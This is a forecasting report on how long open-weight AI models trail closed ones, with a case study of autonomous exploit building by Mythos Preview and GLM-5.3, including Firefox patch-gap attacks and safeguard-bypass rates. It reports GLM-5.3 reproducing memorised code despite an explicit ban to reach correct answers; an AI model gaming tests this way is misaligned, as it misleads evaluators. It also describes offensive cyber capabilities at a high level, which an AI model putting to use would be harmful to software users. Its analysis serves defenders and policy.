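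Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, which Moonshot also used to improve K3. A cap on loss alone would therefore let both sides keep advancing through reinforcement learning.

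The effect of any such agreement on the lag depends mainly on who signs it. A limit that applied only to American closed developers would let open-weight models catch up, while one that also covered Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek might leave the lag about the same.

The November chip rule covers chips, servers and remote access to them, so a developer that has already trained a model can still publish its weights. A House-passed bill would also restrict access to chips, by extending export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. These measures could lengthen the lag only gradually, by making the next models harder to train. A rule from Beijing or Washington against publishing the weights of models above some level of capability would work much faster, and would make past lags almost useless for forecasting.

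## Turning a lag into a forecast date

There are two ways to forecast when an open-weight model will reach a given level of capability. The lag method takes the date a closed model reached that level and adds the usual lag. The trend method extends the trend in past open-weight records to that level, regardless of when a closed model reached it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026. Open-weight models would reach that score in June 2027 by the lag method and in June 2028 by the trend method.

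### When the two methods agree

Suppose both frontiers follow straight lines. At time t, in years, the closed frontier is at a_c + b_c × t and the open-weight frontier is at a_o + b_o × t, where a is the score at time zero and b is the number of points gained per year. Each line reaches a score θ when t = (θ − a)/b, so

lag(θ) = (θ − a_o)/b_o − (θ − a_c)/b_c.

If the slopes are equal, θ cancels out and the lag is (a_c − a_o)/b at every level. The two methods then give the same date. If the slopes differ, each extra point changes the lag by 1/b_o − 1/b_c years, so a lag measured at one level is wrong for any other.

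A small difference in slope changes the lag more as scores rise. The table is based on the assumptions that closed models gain 14 points a year and that the lag was six months at GPT-5's score of 150. The last column gives the lag at a score of 174.

| Open-weight gain per year | Change in lag per point | Lag at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | −3.3 days | 3.4 months |
| 14 points | None | 6 months |
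| 13 points | +2.0 days | 7.6 months |
| 12 points | +4.3 days | 9.4 months |
| 10.4 points | +9.0 days | 13.1 months |

The last row is close to what the ECI shows. Epoch AI's fitted line for the closed frontier rises 14.2 points a year. A line through the ten open-weight records from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 rises 10.4 points a year (calculated for this report from the same table of scores). Going by these two lines, the lag was 6.7 months at a score of 150 and will be 14 months at 174.

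But the open-weight slope is very uncertain. Without Kimi K3, it falls to 8.9 points a year. Yet the open-weight record rose at 18 points a year between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, faster than the closed frontier.

Time horizons also suggest a shrinking lag. The same formula applies if each doubling of the time horizon counts as one unit of progress. With Mozilla's doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with every doubling. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the two slopes differ, or in which direction, so it is worth running both methods.

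### Collecting the waits

The lag method needs a distribution of waits, and the best way to build one is to list capability levels and record how long open-weight models took to reach each one. The table does this for every closed record since the first reasoning models. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the author calculated the waits. Each wait ends when the open model's weights became public. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) gives that date as 27 July for Kimi K3.

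| Closed record | ECI | First open-weight model to reach it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 116 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
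| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | Kimi K2.6 | 195 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | 251 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 228 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 172 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 180 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | None by 1 September | More than 131 days |
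| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | None by 1 September | More than 84 days |

The list leaves out Z.AI's GLM-5.1 because Epoch AI's May table doesn't give its access status. Counting it as open-weight would shorten the waits for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro by 13 days.

A forecast has to use the lag by level, which is much longer on average than the lag by open-weight model. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K3, came out 144 days before K3's weights. But K3 was the first open-weight model to reach three of the levels, and closed models had first reached those between 172 and 251 days earlier. Across the five open-weight releases in the table, the average lag is 121 days by model and 208 days by level.

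The last three rows are censored observations. Dropping them biases the result, because a recent level can only have a completed wait if the wait was short. Statisticians in medicine have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and the usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works here too. It calculates the share of levels still unreached after x days:

S(x) = product of (1 − d/n) over every completed wait up to x days.

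Here d is the number of levels reached after exactly that many days, and n is the number of levels whose wait had lasted at least that long. Fable 5's level, for example, counts towards n only for the first 84 days.

The median wait is 224 days counting only completed waits, and 228 days, or 7.5 months, with the censored ones included. The correction is small because the censored waits are still fairly short. It matters more for a forecast that uses only recent data. Of the five levels first reached since December 2025, two have completed waits, averaging 200 days, and three have censored ones. Including all five raises the estimate to 228 days, although five levels are too few to rely on.

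The method also assumes that lags for the unreached levels will be similar to those for the others. If the newest closed models are harder to catch, for instance because they used much more computing power, the true median lag is longer than the estimate.

### How wide to make the range

The ten completed waits range from under four months to more than nine. Five open-weight releases account for all ten, so the waits are not independent observations.

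A simple way to allow for this is to treat the data as five observations when calculating the range. The logarithms of the ten waits have a standard deviation of 0.30. An 80% range for the next wait is then the median multiplied and divided by

exp(1.53 × 0.30 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 1.65.

The 1.53 comes from Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution to allow for small samples. This gives a range of 4.5 to 12.4 months, which seems about right, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

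This range applies to ECI scores. The range should be wider for a domain with no measured lag of its own, and the factor of two used earlier for biology is a reasonable allowance. Combining the two factors in the same way gives exp(√((ln 1.65)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.35, or a range of about three to 18 months.

Some corrections for known biases no longer apply. The waits already run until an open-weight model has the higher score, so adding two months for that would count it twice. Contamination also needs no correction if the target is an ECI score, because a contaminated score still counts. If the target is a real ability, such as running a whole cyberattack, a score inflated by contamination would make the forecast too early.

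### When will an open-weight model score 174?

Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, reached a score of 174. That score makes a good example because the date a closed model reached it is exact and no open-weight model is close, though it isn't a danger threshold. The model was an unusually big step. Epoch AI's trend line projected that closed models would reach 174 in mid-April 2027, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval for the week of the release was 174.05.

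Kimi K3 has the highest ECI score of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's September data, at 157.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro is surely better, but it has no ECI score, so it can't go into the calculation directly. Reports differ on how much better it is. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, wrote at launch that it had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index. A guess of 164 would place it between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the ECI.

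The forecasts below are the author's calculation.

| Method | Starting point | Pace | Date of reaching 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Fable 5.2's release | Median wait of 7.5 months | Late June 2027 |
| Trend | Line through ten open-weight records | 10.4 points a year | Mid-June 2028 |
| Trend | Same line, with K3.1 Pro at 164 | 12.5 points a year | Early January 2028 |
| Trend | Kimi K3's own score | 14.2 points a year, as for closed models | Late September 2027 |
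| Trend | Kimi K3's own score | 18 points a year, as in early 2026 | Late June 2027 |

The 80% range for the lag method runs from late March to late November 2027. For the line through the ten records, it runs from late January to early November 2028. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one method must be wrong about something.

The lag method probably gives too early a date for open-weight models to catch up, because the current gap is large. When closed models set the ten records that open-weight models have since matched, they led the best open-weight model by 5 to 12 points. Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3 by almost 17 points, or K3.1 Pro by 10 if K3.1 Pro's score is 164. Closed records further above the trend have also tended to take longer to match, though a correlation of 0.41 from so few releases is weak evidence.

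The line through the ten records is probably too pessimistic. It gives the slow progress of 2025 as much weight as the fast progress of 2026, leaves out K3.1 Pro, and puts Kimi K3 three points below its actual score. Its range also covers only the scatter around a straight line, not the chance that a straight line is the wrong shape.

A weighted average of the two distributions keeps both possibilities open. Giving the lag method two thirds of the weight and the ten-record line one third gives a median of **late August 2027**, with an **80% interval from April 2027 to August 2028**. The weights are a judgement, and equal weights would move the median to January 2028 because it would fall in the gap between the two ranges.

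The scores also come from two versions of the index. Epoch AI changed its method before scoring Fable 5.2, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. At 10.4 points a year, one point corresponds to about five weeks, which is small compared with an interval of 16 months.

News about computing power could justify a later forecast date. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced chips may delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, into 2027. A high ECI score for K3.1 Pro would justify an earlier date. If K3.1 Pro scored 169, the same as GPT-6 Astra, it would have only five points left to gain.

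### If nothing happens for a while

A forecast should change as time passes without a crossing. If F(x) is the probability that the wait is at most x, and t months have gone by, the new probability is

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The lag method alone gives a median date of late June 2027. If no open-weight model has reached 174 by 9 May, six months after Fable 5.2's release, the median moves to late July. The shift is only a month because, under this method, the probability of an open-weight model reaching 174 before May was just 28%.

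The combined forecast moves more, because the absence of a crossing is also evidence about which method is right. The lag method gives a 68% chance of a crossing by 9 August 2027, while the ten-record line gives almost none. If no crossing has happened by then, the line's weight should rise from a third to about 60%, and the median would jump to the end of March 2028. A forecaster who only pushed the date back a month at a time would be too slow to recognise that the lag had grown.

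This kind of update requires first checking that no crossing occurred. A model may reach the level months before it has enough benchmark results for an ECI. K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for a month by early December. For that period, the correct entry is "unknown" rather than "no".

### When the closed date is also a forecast

Sometimes no model of any kind has reached the level yet. The open-weight date is then the sum of two uncertain quantities, the closed date and the lag. If their standard deviations are σ_c and σ_L and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is

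√(σ_c² + σ_L² + 2ρσ_cσ_L).

Suppose we want to forecast when open-weight models will reach an ECI of 180. Starting from Fable 5.2's score and adding 14.2 points a year puts closed models there in mid-April 2027. Epoch AI's line, which Fable 5.2 was well above, gives mid-September. The midpoint is about 1 July, and a standard deviation of three months puts both dates within one standard deviation of it. Adding a lag of 7.5 months, also with a standard deviation of about three months, gives a median of mid-February 2028 for open-weight models.

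| Correlation between closed date and lag | Standard deviation | 80% range around February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.3 months | ± 4.2 months |
| 0 | 4.2 months | ± 5.4 months |
| +0.4 | 5.0 months | ± 6.4 months |

The closed date and the lag are negatively correlated if open-weight developers keep to their own schedule. An earlier closed date then means a longer lag, so errors in the two partly cancel. The ECI data suggest this, since open-weight models took longer to match levels that closed models reached ahead of trend. If closed releases had no effect on open-weight progress, the closed date would not help the forecast, and the trend method would be the right one.

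A shared cause would make the correlation between the closed date and the lag positive. If a chip shortage slowed every developer but most affected those with the least computing power, the closed date would be later and the lag would be longer. A forecaster who expects strict chip controls should use a wider range than one who expects current conditions to continue.

### What governments and developers do with the lag

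In Toner's terms, the lag distribution is a forecast of how long the adaptation buffer will last. AISI uses its own estimates similarly, describing the gap as "advance notice" of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's July warning that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare".

In the economic model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, better methods give the biggest spenders new abilities (the performance effect) and make old abilities affordable to more groups (the access effect). The lag for a given ability is the time between these two effects. Because the model holds spending constant, it overestimates the lag if followers are spending more every year.

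For planning, the early end of the range is usually more useful than the median. A software company that needs six months to prepare for attackers with Fable 5.2's level of ability, and will accept a 10% chance of being late, has to be ready by April 2027. It should have started in October 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. Planning for the median would let it start in late February 2027, but with an even chance of being late.

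Until Kimi K3's launch, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort in estimates" that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A lag of that size does not rule out a sudden jump. Kimi K3 raised the open-weight record by more than five points in one release, and anyone watching only the score gap would have had little warning.

Developers also compare models when deciding what to release. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An open-weight release is the most obvious example of a release without comparable safeguards, so a lag forecast also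 gives a rough date for when pressure to loosen closed models' safeguards will begin.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek made comparison with other models the basis of its release policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for putting a model online and publishing its weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). 程 (2026) gives the conditions for each tier in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

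| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference models | Analysis of how close the model is to a red line; strict safeguards, preferably ones that survive release; testing without external filters; a possible staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
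| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Not allowed unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin |

Any DeepSeek model that advances the open-weight frontier in one of these areas is at least L2 by definition. The extra steps could add to the lag whenever DeepSeek leads among open-weight models, though the policy sets no minimum delay. A DeepSeek model that caught up completely with closed models would be L3, and the company might keep its weights private.

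A purely relative rule is weak because it has no fixed ceiling. If Moonshot published a model as capable as Fable 5.2, any slightly weaker model would count as L1 for DeepSeek, however dangerous it was. Each developer could then cite the last release to argue that its own adds little risk. DeepSeek partly guards against this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. It also says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the public summary doesn't specify how much cumulative risk would be too much.

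### Is a lead of months any use?

A buffer of seven or eight months is long enough to patch software or give defenders early access to a model, but far too short to replace a power grid's control systems or build vaccine factories. If the defences that matter most take years, knowing the lag to within a month or two may make little difference.

The best reply is that work on slow defences can start before a closed model shows the ability. Someone starting a two-year project today needs to prepare for what open-weight models will be able to do in two years. With a lag of 7.5 months, that is roughly what closed models will be able to do in 16 or 17 months. Most of the warning then comes from forecasting closed models, and the lag adds a little more.

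This makes the planning possible but much less precise. Epoch AI's prediction interval for a new closed record on 1 January 2027 is 10 ECI points wide, or more than eight months of progress, even though that date is less than seven months after the last model used to fit the line. An ECI score also doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model will have. Slow defences therefore make most sense where they would be useful against many possible threats, such as Toner's examples of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals. A precise estimate of the lag is most useful for short, specific jobs, such as deciding how quickly to fix the flaws that a new closed model has just found.

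## Checking a forecast: autonomous exploit building in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access, for example to someone's files. Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Within about five months, anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability. Few dangerous abilities have such clear dates for both a closed and an open-weight model, so this is a good case for checking the lag method.

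Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to 7 April gives a window from 7 August to 7 November 2026. This calculation is in hindsight, because AISI published the lag only in July. AISI also warned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Using AISI's lag for 2025, which was six to ten months, would have given a window from October 2026 to February 2027.

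On 22 May, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that Mythos-level models would become widely available in six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

### The jump that open-weight models had to match

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but was less sure how much better it was at finding them.

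Cheng and colleagues report Mythos Preview's results on two sets of known flaws. On ExploitBench, with standard protections on, Mythos Preview ran code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same testing software, though one did it for two flaws with proprietary software. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. The testers switched protections off and gave each model two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended, and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

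Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, could already build some exploits against unprotected software two months before Mythos Preview. A forecaster who set the threshold at "builds a working exploit" would have to measure the open-weight lag from February. April is the right starting point only if the exploit must work against normal protections.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend method would therefore have given a much later date than the lag method. If open-weight models had kept trailing the old trend by four to seven months, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027 (this report's calculation).

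### GLM-5.3's launch and its weights

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. They were public by early September at the latest. *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the hosting company Donweb, reports that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects wrote on 6 October that they had been out for more than a month. If the weights came out on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, the wait was 143 days, or 4.7 months. A release a week earlier or later would still fall within the window.

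*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would fit on about ten top gaming graphics cards, compared with 88 for Kimi K3. Most home users couldn't get that many cards, but a small company or a criminal group easily could.

Z.AI's own results suggested that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

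That 54.4% may not be comparable to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company pooled the capabilities that the model showed on each flaw across repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues averaged over the runs instead. Pooling gives much higher scores than averaging. A model that shows a given capability in 40% of its runs has a 78% chance of showing it at least once in three runs.

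### What outside testers found

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.2 had led the open-weight models in July with an ExploitBench score of only 21.4%, so leading them doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

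Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling GLM-5.2's score in CAISI's test would give about 43%, above GPT-5.5's 40.7% but well short of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's study, published on 29 September, found a smaller gap. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to the Donweb post. If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time, so this result can't show which model is better. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

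Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, and the study presents those models' safeguards as a reason to prefer them. Anthropic had also justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that the ability would spread. But a company gains little from announcing that a free model nearly equals one it considered too dangerous to sell. The safeguards result needs the most caution, because Anthropic was testing its own safeguards against a rival's.

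Irregular, a security testing company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

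Irregular usually scores closed models by the share of all runs that succeed, not by the number of scenarios a model completes at least once. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, so its share would be 23% even if it had succeeded on every run of those three. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. GLM-5.3 was therefore behind Mythos Preview on this test, assuming that Irregular used the same scenarios for both.

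Irregular found the cheating in other tests. In one set, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. The instructions didn't prohibit this, but remembering the original code can reveal what the testers changed, which wouldn't help with a real flaw that was already in the original. In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly banned the model from reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

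Closed models also use remembered code, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look longer or shorter. But it makes any test of finding flaws in well-known programs less convincing. The 13 attack scenarios were a separate test.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has 200 million users. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the browser, it publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. Attackers can learn about the flaw from that code during this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap.

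In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only the information available when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six. In each case, a user who opened a web page would have lost a private file to the attacker without clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards interfered.

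This is the best evidence that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. The software was in real use with its protections on, and every version was released after GLM-5.3, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

The attacks cost about $1,000 each, not counting most of the preparation. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives the same figure. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment to work in. That averages about $17,000 or more for each of the six versions. An attacker would also need someone able to do the preparation.

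The six successes were not independent either. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that those attempts might have succeeded with better prompts or a stronger open-weight model.

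### Five months or six to seven

Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Most of the difference between these estimates of the lag comes from when each count ends.

Of the closed models that Mantell and Stewart compared with GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview was the first to score at least as high on the Cyber ECI (165 against 160). From its announcement on 7 April to 23 October, when they reported Epoch AI's estimate, is 6.5 months. From the same date to the release of GLM-5.3's weights is 4.7 months. The other eight weeks passed without a better open-weight model on the index. (This is the author's reconstruction, and Epoch AI's matching rule may be slightly different.)

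Whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level is still disputed. Like Mythos Preview, it could build a complete exploit against protected software, but it scored five points lower. Press reports on the same Anthropic study described this result differently. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) presented GLM-5.3 as falling just short of Mythos Preview, while *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) put the two models in the same class.

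The table shows how different thresholds affect the retrospective forecast. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, announced the first match in its *Alert*, and the last match comes from AISI's December comparison with Mythos 5.

| Threshold | First open-weight model to reach it | Wait from 7 April | Between 7 August and 7 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws as well as Mythos | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 2.3 months | No, too early |
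| Builds complete exploits against protected software | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | 4.7 months | Yes |
| Scores 165 on the Cyber ECI | None by 23 October | More than 6.5 months | Unknown |
| Attacks whole networks about as well as Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 6.9 months | Yes, by three days |

Anthropic's forecast from May has the same problem. If "Mythos-level" means able to build complete exploits, Anthropic overestimated how long catching up would take, since GLM-5.3's weights came out only about 14 weeks after the forecast. If it means an equal score on the Cyber ECI, the forecast could still prove right.

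For someone defending a browser, completing a task is a better threshold than matching a score, because a working attack does the same damage even if the model that built it scores below Mythos Preview on an index. But the threshold has to name the target, since GLM-5.3 could break into Firefox but not Chrome. Scores, however, can show progress before a model completes the task. GLM-5.2's 21.4% on ExploitBench showed that it could do part of the work, even though it might not have completed any exploits.

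### What defenders did with the time

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 flaws in an early build of Firefox, according to SecureWorld. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

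Part of that surge was due to money. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, and organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on earlier models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, found only one minor flaw in it using Mythos Preview, which also raised four false alarms. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the security company Aisle claimed its own AI tools outperformed Mythos in several tests. Defenders may therefore have gained as much from the funding and the urgency as from the model.

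Defenders' access to the closed models was also interrupted during the preparation time. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with more safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, citing a reported way around the safeguards and concerns about foreign access. A forecaster who counts the whole lag as time for defensive work is assuming that defenders can use the closed models throughout.

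Finding flaws early did not make Firefox safe from GLM-5.3 in the autumn. Each published fix gave attackers new information, so defenders also had to deliver fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. But if a fix became public just after one weekly update and shipped in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could still have up to five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

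Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October and thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is useful evidence about harm, but it doesn't affect the capability forecast. Attackers may not have wanted to use the model, victims may not have noticed attacks, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to look.

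### Writing forecasts that someone can score

A forecast that "open-weight models will reach Mythos level by November" leaves too much room for argument afterwards. The following version would have been easier to judge:

> By 7 November 2026, a developer will have published the weights of a model that can build a working exploit for a current release of Firefox or Chrome. The browser's normal protections must be on, and no human may help once the attempt begins. Each attempt may take up to 48 hours and $2,000 of computing. An independent tester must report the result by 7 February 2027.

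GLM-5.3 met this standard. The wording is based on an experiment that had already happened, so choosing a fair standard in April would have been harder. A forecaster could instead have used an existing test and specified the score, the number of attempts and the test version.

The separate date for reporting matters because test results can come out weeks after a model's weights. GLM-5.3's weights were public around the end of August, but CAISI's assessment came out in mid-September and the Firefox results on 30 October. Someone checking the forecast in early September would have had little beyond Z.AI's own scores and might have judged it to be wrong. If nobody runs the test before the reporting deadline, the result should be "unknown".

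The forecast should also rule out memorized answers, which it can do by requiring a browser version newer than the model instead of a set of old, published flaws. The tester should preferably not sell either model being compared.

Finally, the forecast needs a probability. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from particular pairs of models, and AISI doesn't state how likely the next lag is to fall within it. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the forecast doesn't define "Mythos level", its score can depend on how the judge interprets the term. Someone who gave an 80% chance of reaching that level by 7 November would score 0.04 if the judge counted exploits against Firefox, but 0.64, sixteen times worse, if the judge required a Cyber ECI of 165 and no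 open-weight model had reached it.

Even a clear success would be weak support for the lag method, because a forecaster who had said "within a year" would also have been right about GLM-5.3. To tell a good method from a lucky one, forecasters would have to record predictions for many separate thresholds before the results are known, using ranges narrow enough that they could turn out wrong.
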